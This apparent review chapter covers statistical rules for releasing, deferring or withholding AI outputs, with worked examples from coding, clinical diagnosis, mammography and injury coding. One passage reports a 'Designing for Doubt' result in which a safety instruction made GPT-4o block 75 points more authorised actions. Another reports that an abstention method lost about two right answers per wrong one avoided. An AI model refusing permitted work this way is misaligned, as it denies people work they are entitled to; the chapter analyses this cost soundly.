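An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that allows for repeated checks. It works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "this system can't solve this task". If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth after the next bet is never more than the current wealth:

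E[Wₜ | everything up to step t − 1] ≤ Wₜ₋₁

Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches a high level:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 10%, the wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however many bets the gambler makes. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 10. The betting certificate in the previous section used the same inequality on a fixed set of calibration cases.

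Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, apply this to systems in which one component writes a candidate, another scores it, and the first revises it. Their rule works as follows:

1. Before deployment, run the system on tasks with known answers and collect the scores of wrong candidates. Keep only the highest, because these are the errors most likely to get through.
2. During use, compare each new score with this pool of n scores. If k of them are at least as high, set p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).
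3. Multiply the evidence by a factor that is larger when p is smaller. The factor must average at most 1 if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
4. Release the current candidate when the evidence reaches 1/α. If this hasn't happened by the last permitted step, abstain.

If a task is *infeasible*, meaning the system can't reliably solve it, the chance that the rule releases anything is at most α. The rule doesn't limit how often an early, wrong candidate is released on a task the system would eventually have solved. It assumes that on infeasible tasks, a high score at the next step is no more likely than in the pool, whatever has happened so far.

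### What the release rule did on programming tasks

Cho and Sun tested the rule on Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote ten candidate solutions in sequence for each problem. Each candidate's score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and it counted as right if it also passed 70 hidden tests. At least one candidate was right on 148 problems, and none was right on the other 30.

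The table compares the rule with three simpler ones. The entropy rule releases an answer when the model is confident in its wording, and the stability rule does so when the score is high and steady. The single-step rule releases an answer as soon as one p is at or below α. The last column shows the result of the net benefit formula at t = 0.8 for all 178 problems, with nothing subtracted for extra steps.

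| Rule | Released, no right candidate | Released, a right candidate exists | Wrong among the latter | Average release step, same problems | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% | 2.0 | −0.258 |
| Stability | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% | 2.5 | 0.506 |
| Single step, α = 0.20 | 6.7% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 1.4 | 0.669 |
| Single step, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – | – | 0 |
| E-process, α = 0.20 | 3.3% | 80.4% | 0% | 4.3 | 0.646 |
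| E-process, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77.0% | 0% | 6.3 | 0.640 |
| E-process, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 7.2 | 0.590 |

The single-step rule releases nothing at α = 0.10 because 24 of the 170 wrong candidates in the pool had passed every visible test, so even a perfect score gives a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. The e-process can still release at α = 0.10 because it combines several such scores.

At an exchange rate of 4, however, the single-step rule with α = 0.20 has the highest net benefit, and it finishes about three steps sooner than the e-process at the same α. The e-process is better only if a wrong program counts for more than about 4.8 right ones (t above 0.83). It made no false releases at α = 0.10, but it was tested on only 30 problems, so the true rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

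One problem shows how the evidence builds up. It asked for a program that recognises Armstrong numbers, which equal the sum of their digits, each raised to the power of the number of digits. The first candidate was wrong, and all later ones were correct and passed every visible test. Each perfect score multiplied the evidence by about 1.56, and the evidence exceeded 10 at step seven, five steps after the first correct candidate.

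The other problem was to decide whether two lists follow the same pattern. All ten candidates were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. The evidence therefore grew by a factor of 1.185 per step and reached 5.5 after ten steps, so the system abstained. If the evidence had kept growing at that rate, the system would have released a wrong program at step 14.

That example casts doubt on the assumption behind the guarantee. Only about 21% of the pool's scores were this high, so the rule counts each such score as mild evidence that the system can solve the problem. But if the model keeps resubmitting much the same program, the next score will almost certainly be just as high, so the repetition adds no information. Cho and Sun show that a mismatch of up to ε per step can raise the limit from α to α(1 + Mε)ᵀ over T steps, where M is the largest factor one step can contribute. With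 M = 2, ε = 0.05 and ten steps, a 10% limit becomes 26%. This is a reason for operators to keep the step limit low, and probably to count a repeated candidate only once.

### Checking a cap after every output

A company may also want to check, after every order, whether the error rate among accepted orders is still within its cap. A one-shot certificate doesn't allow this, and it becomes invalid if the company keeps training the agent. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this with a separate e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds.

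For each threshold, let x be 1 − α for an accepted error, −α for an accepted hit and 0 for a withheld output, as in the LEC method described earlier. After each output, the method updates the evidence that the threshold is safe:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 − λ · x)

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the true error rate is at or above the cap, x averages at least zero, so the evidence isn't expected to grow. With a 5% cap and λ = 0.5, a hit multiplies the evidence by 1.025 and an error multiplies it by 0.525, so one error cancels the gain from about 26 hits. The system uses the loosest threshold whose evidence has reached the required level, and withholds everything if no threshold has reached it.

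Certifying a threshold under a strict cap takes a lot of evidence, because the published formula for λ sets small bets when the cap is low. With a 5% cap and δ = 5%, certifying one of 15 thresholds would take about 2,300 accepted outputs with no errors. In the experiments, the researchers built up evidence on calibration data before deployment.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, but it allows the error rate to exceed α by a margin that shrinks as the number of accepted outputs grows. It also requires that looser thresholds never have lower error rates, and that a safe threshold doesn't later become unsafe. If conditions may change, the operator can start collecting evidence again at set times, though each restart uses roughly 100 to 400 rounds.

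Khosravi and Huo tested the method on question sets from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. They report how often the observed error rate exceeded the cap, which is a stricter test than the guarantee requires.

| Test | Streams over the cap | How much the method accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Eight question sets, several caps | 0 of 480 | 52.7% on average at each set's main cap |
| Five settings in which the model kept training during use | 0 of 100 | at least 50% in each |
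| Sixteen deliberately unfavourable orderings | 0 of 160 | nothing in 9 of 16 settings |

According to the abstract, the method never refuses everything, but in the last row it does. Stopping may well be right when conditions turn bad, although a company would need a plan for it. The caps in the second row were loose, from 15% to 40%.

The method checks whether every output was right, including those it withholds. In the paper's main example, a hospital limits the share of released answers that fail an automatic check on dosages and contraindications. If the hospital can run that check before release, it should block every answer that fails. The method makes more sense when the result arrives later, as with the purchasing company's final invoice. But an order the company withholds never produces an invoice. Checking only accepted outputs keeps the limit valid, but the system can then never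 certify a looser threshold.

### A certificate for a fixed number of attempts

An e-process isn't necessary if the number of attempts has a fixed limit. In *CP-AGENT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrate each attempt separately for an agent that solves competitive programming problems. After each attempt, the agent submits its program, revises it or gathers more information, for example by generating more tests.

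On held-out problems, the researchers count how often the agent submits a wrong program at step t and how often it submits a right one, among problems still unfinished at that step. Exact binomial bounds turn these counts into an upper limit qₜ on the chance of a wrong submission and a lower limit hₜ on the chance of a right one. The chance of submitting a right program within T steps, before any wrong one, is then at least

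(1 − q₁) · … · (1 − q_T) − (1 − h₁) · … · (1 − h_T)

The first product is the lowest possible chance that the agent gets through all T steps without a wrong submission, and the second is the highest possible chance that it gets through them without a correct one. If q is 2% and h is 30% at each of five steps, the certificate is 0.904 − 0.168, or about 74%. If those were the exact rates, the true chance of success would be 80%.

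The method can also set a score threshold that limits the share of wrong programs among those submitted at each step. This avoids the retry problem, because if at most 10% of submissions are wrong at every step, at most 10% are wrong overall. A gate that accepts 2% of bad attempts doesn't limit this share, because the problems left for later attempts may be mostly ones the agent can't solve.

The calibration problems must come from the same source as the new ones, but attempts at the same problem can depend on each other. The operator must also fix the candidate versions of the agent and the step limit in advance. With five versions and five steps, Wang and colleagues calculate each basic bound at an error level of 0.0005. At that level, showing that the chance of a wrong submission is below 10% takes at least 73 unfinished problems with no wrong submissions. There may not be that many at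 later steps.

The full agent raised the share of problems solved on the first submission from 25.8% to 48.5% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems. On ICPC-Eval, where it could revise its program up to five times, the score rose by 11.0%. These gains do not show whether the certificate holds on new problems.

### When to give up partway

An agent can also stop before it has anything to submit, which saves the cost of the remaining steps. This is known as *dynamic abstention*. Let a be the reward for abstaining now, m the cost of the next step, and V′ the value of the agent's position after that step. The value of the current position is

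V = max(a, E[V′] − m)

The agent should quit when E[V′] − m falls below a. At the end of the task, the choice is between using the output, worth p · b − (1 − p) · c, and abstaining, worth a. If a is zero, the two are equal when p is c/(b + c), the same break-even probability as before.

Comparing p with the break-even probability before a task is finished can make an agent quit too early. Suppose a half-finished purchase order has a 0.70 chance of being right, finishing it costs €1, and abstaining is worth nothing. With b = €10 and c = €40, a policy of always sending the finished order would lose €5 on average, before the cost of finishing. But suppose finishing the order will revise its chance of being right to either 0.95 or 0.45, with equal probability. The company would send the order at 0.95, gaining €7.50 on average, and withhold it at 0.45. Continuing is therefore worth 0.5 × €7.50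 − €1 = €2.75, so the agent should finish the order.

This calculation depends on being able to withhold the order later. If the agent's next step sends the order immediately, continuing loses €5 plus the cost of the step, and the agent should stop. An agent can thus reasonably explore when its probability of success is fairly low, as long as that probability meets the full threshold before the agent takes any action it can't reverse.

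The rule needs an estimate of future success, which is hard to get early in a run. The early predictors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested may still detect hard tasks. That is enough to decide when to give up, but not when to restart the same task.

### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Accurate failure prediction doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. A warning or a restart can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let F be the number of failing runs that a predictor flags and S the number of successful runs it flags by mistake. If intervening rescues a share r of the first group and disrupts a share d of the second, the number of successes changes by

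r · F − d · S

Suppose a predictor monitors the purchasing agent's 1,000 orders and flags 80% of the 240 that would fail (192 orders) and 10% of the 760 that would succeed (76 orders). If a warning rescues 20% of the flagged orders that would fail and disrupts 60% of those that would succeed, the company gains 38 good orders and loses 46. With the same predictor and warning, an agent that would get only 400 of its 1,000 orders right would gain 96 and lose 24. The warning helps the weaker agent because that agent has more failures to rescue and fewer successes to disrupt.

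In *Designing for Doubt*, the safety instruction raised the share of hazards GPT-4o blocked by 30 percentage points but cut the share of authorised actions it completed by 75 points. If one request in ten were hazardous, the instruction would block 30 more hazards per 1,000 requests and stop 675 authorised actions. Blocking a hazard would have to be worth more than 22 completed actions to justify the instruction. The checkpoint improved both rates for the same model.

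A predictor's AUROC can't be used to determine r or d. To measure them, the company could intervene in a random half of the flagged runs and leave the rest alone. The difference in success rates between the two groups shows whether the intervention helps. If a run could do irreversible harm, the company should conduct this trial in a sandbox first.

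## What happens to rejected outputs, and what does the whole system gain?

So far, an order that the purchasing company holds back has counted as zero. But the employee still needs the chairs, so a clerk checks the draft, corrects it and sends it out. The clerk's time costs money, and the clerk sometimes makes mistakes. Both affect where the threshold should be.

### The threshold when a clerk handles the rest

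Suppose the clerk gets a reviewed order right with probability h, and each review costs r. A good order is worth b and a bad one costs c, whoever sends it. In the section on net benefit, b was the clerk's time saved. Here that time appears separately as r, so b has to exclude it. Reviewing an order is worth on average

h · b − (1 − h) · c − r

and sending it unchecked is worth p · b − (1 − p) · c. Sending it unchecked is at least as good when

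p ≥ h − r / (b + c)

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) uses a model of this kind for a person who either accepts an AI recommendation at no cost or solves the task at a fixed cost.

If reviews were free, the company would send an order unchecked only if the agent was at least as likely as the clerk to get it right. The more a review costs, the lower the threshold. With b = 1, c = 4 and h = 0.95, a review cost of 1 gives a threshold of 0.75, and the company accepts 60% of the example's orders. A review cost of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.90, and the company accepts 30%. The table shows the results for all 1,000 orders, in units of one good order.

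| Accepted without review | Good orders in the end | Total value, review costs 1 | Total value, review costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | −250 | 500 |
| 300 | 950 | 50 | 575 |
| 600 | 920 | 200 | 500 |
| 800 | 870 | 150 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 760 | −200 | −200 |

Accepting the first 300 orders doesn't reduce the number of good ones, because the agent gets 95% of them right, the same as the clerk. Accepting the next 300 saves 300 reviews but results in 30 fewer good orders, so it is worthwhile only if reviews are expensive.

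At a cost of 1, however, a review is worth 0.95 − 0.20 − 1 = −0.25, so the company would do better to drop a doubtful order than to review it. The threshold of 0.75 applies only if every order has to go out. If the company can also drop orders, the threshold is the larger of h − r/(b + c) and the break-even probability c/(b + c), which here is 0.8. The company should pay for a review only when it costs less than 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

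### When the clerk has too little time

Compared with sending an order unchecked, a review gains

(h − p) · (b + c) − r

so the clerk should start with the orders that have the lowest p. Suppose a review costs 0.25, the clerk can check 200 of the 1,000 orders, and every order has to go out. The clerk takes groups 4 and 5, the other 800 go out unchecked, and the total value is 300 instead of 575. One more review, of an order in group 3, would add 0.25 × 5 − 0.25 = 1 unit. The shortage thus has the same effect as raising the cost of a review from 0.25 to 1.25, which puts the threshold at 0.70. It also gives the company a price for extra help: it could pay up to €10 more per review than it pays now.

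If the company can discard orders, it should send the 600 orders in groups 1 and 2, have the clerk review any 200 of the 400 doubtful orders, and drop the other 200. This plan is worth 400. Any 200 will do because, in this simple model, the clerk's chance of success is always 0.95.

A fixed threshold also produces an uneven workload. If the agent drafts 50 orders a day and each has a 40% chance of falling below the threshold, the clerk gets 20 on average. But a clerk who has time for only 20 will fall behind on 44% of days, and one who has time for 25 will fall behind on about 6%.

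A reviewer may need to check only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scored all ten, and a rule chose which ones to ask a human about. Using 3,408 conference submissions, they predicted each paper's average review score. With human judgments on only three aspects, the average prediction error was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten.

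The best aspects to ask about were those where human judgments varied in ways that the model's scores missed, and where this variation affected the final score. A large gap between human and model scores did not by itself make an aspect worth asking about, because a constant bias is easy to correct. By the same reasoning, a purchasing clerk might check only the freight terms on a doubtful order and so get through more orders. In the experiment, though, another language model extracted the "human" judgments from existing reviews, so Tan and colleagues expect larger errors in real use.

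### Learning to defer

The formula above assumes that the clerk is equally good at every order. *Learning to defer* drops this assumption. The system estimates both the agent's chance of success p(x) and the reviewer's chance h(x) on each case x, and defers when

h(x) − p(x) > r / (b + c)

Tan and colleagues cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples. Such methods typically train a rule for handing off whole cases, or train the model and the rule together to get the best joint result.

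Suppose half of the 300 orders in group 2 are for office goods, which the clerk gets right 99% of the time, and half are for technical parts, which the clerk gets right 80% of the time. The agent gets 85% of each kind right, and a review costs 0.25 units. Deferring the office orders to the clerk gains 0.45 units each, or 67.5 in total. Deferring the technical orders loses 0.50 units each, or 75 in total. A company that knew only the clerk's average of 89.5% would set the threshold at 0.845, accept all 300 orders and miss the 67.5 units.

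Deferral can achieve more when the person and the agent fail on different cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) makes the correlation between their errors central to its theory. If each fails on 10% of cases, even perfect routing leaves 10% wrong when those cases are the same, but 1% when their failures are independent.

For this reason, a test of the whole system needs the reviewer's hit rate on the rejected cases, which may be harder than average. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) measures it this way for people who classify images that an AI system is unsure about. With A the accepted fraction, H the accepted hit rate and h_R the reviewer's hit rate on rejected cases,

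system hit rate = A · H + (1 − A) · h_R

Suppose the clerk gets 98% of the orders in groups 1 and 2 right but only 90% of the other 400. A test on randomly chosen orders would still show about 95%. But if the company accepts groups 1 and 2, 90% of all orders would be right in the end, compared with 92% if the clerk were about 95% accurate on every group.

To learn h(x), the company also needs the clerk's results on orders it would normally accept. The clerk no longer sees these orders once the agent is in use, so the company has to send the clerk a random sample of them.

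### Right answers lost to abstention

If nobody reviews the rejected outputs, the good ones among them are lost. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, counted these losses for a method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Şenol tested 11 models on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and compared the method with a baseline prompt that asked the model to reason and then always answer.

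| Questions | Method | Answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Always answers | 100% | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Threshold 0.90 | 87.6% | 78.6% | 8.9% |
| Natural Questions | Always answers | 100% | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| Natural Questions | Threshold 0.90 | 83.0% | 55.6% | 27.4% |

On TruthfulQA, each model abstained on about 100 questions, and the baseline had answered 69% of these correctly. The baseline got the other 31% wrong, compared with 13% of all questions, so the selection was still much better than chance. But the method lost about two right answers for every wrong one it avoided. It is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good, which means a break-even probability above about 0.66.

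The second test used 300 questions from Natural Questions and five of the models. The method avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it lost. The baseline was wrong much more often on these questions, so a withheld answer was less likely to be right.

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 on TruthfulQA lowered the share of questions answered by less than one percentage point, because the models rated most items highly. The method takes three model calls instead of one. Şenol did not compare it with a simpler confidence score at the same accepted fraction, so it is unclear whether the extra calls are worthwhile.

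When asked directly, eight of the 11 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, answered between 89.0% and 89.2% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. Models that differ so much in size would not normally score so similarly, so flawed questions or the scoring may have limited the scores. In that case, some of the "wrong" answers may not have been the models' mistakes.

Şenol measured the answers given and the answers withheld, but not what happens after an abstention. If a person answered the withheld questions, the right answers would be delayed instead of lost, but this would take about 100 reviews per 817 questions.

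### Clinical agents that defer to doctors

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an acceptance threshold on a multi-step agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The agent runs on Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital's own computers, so patient records don't have to leave the building.

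The agent correctly diagnosed 84.0% of 551 acute-care cases from the MIRA-v2 set. The researchers then ranked the cases by different scores and accepted the top half.

| Score | Right among the accepted half | Full consultations per case |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the diagnosis | 89.8% | 1 |
| Evidence sufficiency | 98.9% | 1 |
| Agreement between five runs | 98.9% | 5 |

Evidence sufficiency works as follows:

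1. When the agent is ready to submit a diagnosis, the system removes the diagnosis and the agent's reasoning from the record. It keeps the patient's answers, the examination findings and the test results.
2. The same language model reads this masked record and rates whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, on five levels from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient".
3. The system reads the probability that the model gives to each level, without generating any text. It corrects for the model's general preference for some levels, which it measures with inputs that have no content.
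4. The score is the average of the five levels, valued at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and weighted by their corrected probabilities.

If the corrected probabilities are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.875. Masking prevents a persuasive but wrong explanation from raising the score. Reading the probabilities also avoids ties, which were common when the researchers had the model write a number instead, because it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases. The extra step adds less than 0.3% to consultation time.

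The method's weakness is that it doesn't check the diagnosis itself. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, and the evidence scored 0.853, high enough for acceptance. Although the evidence was good, the agent misread it in the first run and diagnosed biliary colic. In the other four runs, it correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis.

### The 95% target and the three tiers

For new patients, Qiu and colleagues fix the threshold in advance on a calibration set of 120 to 300 local cases, at the score that half of those cases reach. They then test whether at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are right. With m accepted calibration cases and an observed hit rate H, the test uses the *Wilson lower bound*:

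L = [H + z²/2m − z · √(H(1 − H)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

where z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. The threshold passes if L is at least 0.95. With 150 accepted cases, that allows three errors. The exact binomial bound would allow only two, because the Wilson bound is an approximation and here slightly less strict.

The procedure has three tiers. If the threshold on evidence sufficiency passes, the hospital uses single consultations. If it fails, the hospital applies the same test to a threshold on agreement between five runs. If that fails too, clinicians review every case. Testing two tiers on the same data can double the 5% risk of passing a bad threshold.

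The researchers tested the procedure on 200 random splits of each set of cases into calibration and test cases. A *false certification* is a split in which a threshold passes on the calibration cases but fewer than 95% of accepted diagnoses are right on the test cases.

| Cases | Number | Right, all cases | Right, top half, single run | Divisions with everything sent to clinicians | False certifications |
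|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2, seven acute conditions | 551 | 84.0% | 98.9% | 1% | 0% |
| CDM, acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.5% | 96.7% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| VivaBench, nine specialty groups (target 90%) | 274 | 48.2% | 55.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 181 | 92.3% | 98.9% | 72% | 0% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 181 | 86.2% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging | 181 | 79.0% | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

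On MIRA-v2, single consultations passed in 98% of divisions. On CDM they passed in only 17.5%, and nearly all the other divisions moved to five runs, where 99.0% of the top half were right. Five runs help when the agent sometimes misreads good evidence. They didn't help on VivaBench, where the agent was wrong in all five runs on 31 of 225 cases and usually gave five different wrong diagnoses. A much stronger agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised the hit rate in the top half to 86.1%, still below even the relaxed target.

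A division in which no threshold passed counts as a success in the low false-certification rates. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the liver records, a threshold passed in three of the 200 divisions, and all three missed the target on the test cases. A rare pass after many failures is therefore suspect, as with the certified thresholds discussed earlier.

On the full liver records, the accepted half was 98.9% correct, but it contained only about 60 calibration cases, so a single error was enough to fail the test. Even a pass would give little evidence about the harder diagnosis, because all the accepted cases were hepatocellular carcinoma, the more common of the two cancers in the set. A keyword search of the imaging reports was as accurate overall as the agent.

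### What the clinical study leaves out

Qiu and colleagues measured only the accepted part of the system. On MIRA-v2, the deferred half contained 85 of the agent's 88 errors, but no clinician reviewed those cases for the study. The whole system would be right in about 97% of cases if clinicians diagnosed 95% of the deferred cases correctly, and in 92% if they diagnosed 85% correctly. To know whether acceptance increases errors, a hospital would also need the clinicians' accuracy on the accepted half, where they might match or outperform the agent.

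The study's cost figures also leave out clinicians' time. They count only computing, so sending every patient to a clinician appears to cost nothing. A hospital needs both h and r to choose a threshold with the formula at the start of this section, and the study provides neither. The study set its 50% accepted fraction and 95% target in advance.

All the data are retrospective, and the researchers registered the analysis only after completing it. They removed 23 pancreatic cancer cases from MIRA-v2 because those diagnoses depended heavily on imaging. The same language model made the diagnoses and graded whether they were correct. A larger model's grades matched on 99.5% of MIRA-v2 cases, but on only 96 of 100 CDM cases and 86% to 90% of VivaBench cases. When the target allows 5% errors, different grades on 4% of cases could change whether a threshold meets it. One of the two lead authors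 works for Mindray, a medical device maker. According to the paper, the company did not fund the study or take part in its design or analysis.

### Epilepsy prescriptions in Uganda

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, studied a setting where reviewers are scarce. Their system reads clinic notes on children with epilepsy and predicts which drugs the doctor prescribed. It learns written rules about local practice from the records of 50 patients in Cohort A and revises them over 15 rounds. It scores a prescription by combining the suggestions of the five best versions of these rules. The researchers collected Cohort B separately.

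| Accepted cases | Cohort A: accepted | Cohort A: matches the doctor | Cohort B: accepted | Cohort B: matches the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at least 0.95 | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |
| Score at least 0.90 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Score at least 0.85 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| Top half | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |

The abstract's main claim of 95% precision on the most confident half and 99% on the most confident quarter comes from Cohort B. In Cohort A, the figures were 90% and 96%. At a threshold of 0.85, the system accepted the same share of cases in both cohorts but made almost twice as many errors in Cohort A.

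The score also does not directly estimate the chance of a match. Each version suggests three prescriptions, which get weights of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04. Even if all five versions put the same prescription first, it scores only 0.85 unless some versions list it again in second or third place. A score of 0.95 therefore requires the versions to agree on a prescription and some of them to list it more than once.

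Like the clinical-agent study, this one measured only the accepted cases, and its design cannot test the whole system. It counts a recommendation as correct if it matches the treating doctor's prescription, so a doctor who handled the deferred cases would be correct by definition. The prescription may also reflect what the clinic had in stock or what the family could afford. Rajesh and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and they say any real use would need a clinician to oversee every recommendation. The accepted cases would still take some clinician time, so the saving would be the difference between a specialist's review and this lighter check.

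### Breast screening, with people included

Mammography studies come closer to measuring a whole system. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each image, and if they disagree, another reader decides. An AI system can clear the lowest-risk images, replace one reader or add an opinion.

Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI model's reading and when to defer to clinicians. On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual procedure, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The figures cover accepted and deferred cases together, but they come from past records, and Google DeepMind calls the medical settings hypothetical. For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved results with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule for deferring could have produced a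 significant improvement.

Thresholds can also divide cases three ways. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which the AI system cleared normal images, radiologists read moderate-risk images, and women with suspicious images were recalled for further tests without a radiologist reading their images first. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, while the share of cancers found was no worse within the study's margin.

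Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but the rate at which women came back for more tests rose by nearly as much. These figures cover both the images the AI system cleared and those that people read. However, cancers in cleared images may be found only later, so a full count needs follow-up.

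*AI-Supported Double Mammogram Reading Improves Detection Rate* (HealthDay, 2025) describes a German study of 463,094 women in ordinary screening, 260,739 of them with AI support. The detection rate was higher with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of further tests was no higher. The study measured the final decisions of radiologists and AI together. Because radiologists chose whether to use AI, other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

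An AI system can also create work. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude from a meta-analysis that using AI to clear low-risk images consistently halves radiologists' workload. Replacing the second reader with AI, however, may only move the work to the people who settle disagreements. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers did an extra review whenever the AI system flagged a woman whom the human readers had cleared, and a team member timed these reviews with a stopwatch. The studies of language-model agents above did not measure this review time, which is r in the threshold formula.

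Testing the AI system alone can lead to a threshold that is hard to use. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds for three AI systems on mammograms from 663,606 patients in Moscow. One version of its modified net benefit formula subtracts correctly cleared women, which penalises right decisions. With the new thresholds, the systems found up to 99% of cases but in the worst case correctly cleared only 48% of healthy women, compared with 75% before. At that rate, radiologists would have to review the mammograms of about 505 healthy women per 1,000 screened, instead of 243. The abstract also reports a threefold drop in false positives, which contradicts the fall in the share of healthy women cleared.

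### Injury codes at a statistical office

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used automatic acceptance for years in its routine coding of workplace injuries. It collects short descriptions of injuries and turns each into six codes, all of which staff used to assign by hand. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* gives the example of an employee who strained their lower back while trying to catch a falling patient. Separate codes record the employee's occupation, the strain, the lower back, the event, the patient as the source of the injury, and any secondary source.

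The Bureau introduced the system in stages, starting with occupation codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives these shares for five of the six:

| Survey year | Occupation | Type of injury | Body part | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 14% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 59% |
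| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% |

In 2020, staff deliberately coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" because the model had not seen such cases before, which lowered the automatic share that year. After the Bureau added these cases to the training data, the automatic share rose to about 92% of all codes.

In a set of slides, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains how to choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the bureau uses the model's code if its confidence is high enough and the human code otherwise. It compares the combined set with a gold standard of correct codes, then picks the threshold that gives the best overall quality. This tests the whole system, including the human coders' mistakes.

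The method leaves out the cost of the coders' time, which amounts to setting r to zero. Including that cost would lower the threshold, and the office would accept more codes. The slides also recommend holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the system. If staff also code that sample, the office can keep comparing the model with its coders on cases that would otherwise have been accepted automatically.

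## Why can a sound threshold fail after deployment?

A threshold that kept the error rate within its limit on last year's cases can fail to do so this year without anyone noticing, because the cases can change and most changes can't be found by searching for a keyword. Covid was an exception in 2020, when staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics could identify injury reports unlike any in their model's training data because those reports mentioned it.

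### When the cases or the model change

Suppose the purchasing company keeps its cut-off at 0.80, and employees start asking for more unusual items. The five score groups now contain 150, 250, 250, 200 and 150 orders, but orders with a given score are right as often as before. Or suppose the mix of orders stays the same, but a supplier renumbers its catalogue and the hit rate in group 2 falls from 85% to 75%. The scores don't reflect this, because the scorer has no information about the new catalogue.

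| Situation | Accepted fraction | Miss rate among accepted | Net benefit at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original orders | 60% | 10% | 0.300 |
| Harder requests, cut-off stays at 0.80 | 40% | 11.3% | 0.175 |
| Harder requests, accepted fraction stays at 60% | 60% | 17.5% | 0.075 |
| New catalogue, cut-off stays at 0.80 | 60% | 15% | 0.150 |

When requests get harder, a fixed cut-off limits the harm because the company accepts fewer orders, but the clerk then gets 600 orders instead of 400. If the company keeps the clerk's load at 400 by always accepting the top 60%, it must accept 200 orders from group 3, and the miss rate rises to 17.5%. With the new catalogue, the accepted fraction stays at 60%, so a manager who watches only that number won't notice the problem.

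A rising hit rate among accepted orders can also be misleading. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, find that larger random errors in a score can raise the average quality of accepted cases when the cut-off is fixed, but never when the accepted fraction is fixed.

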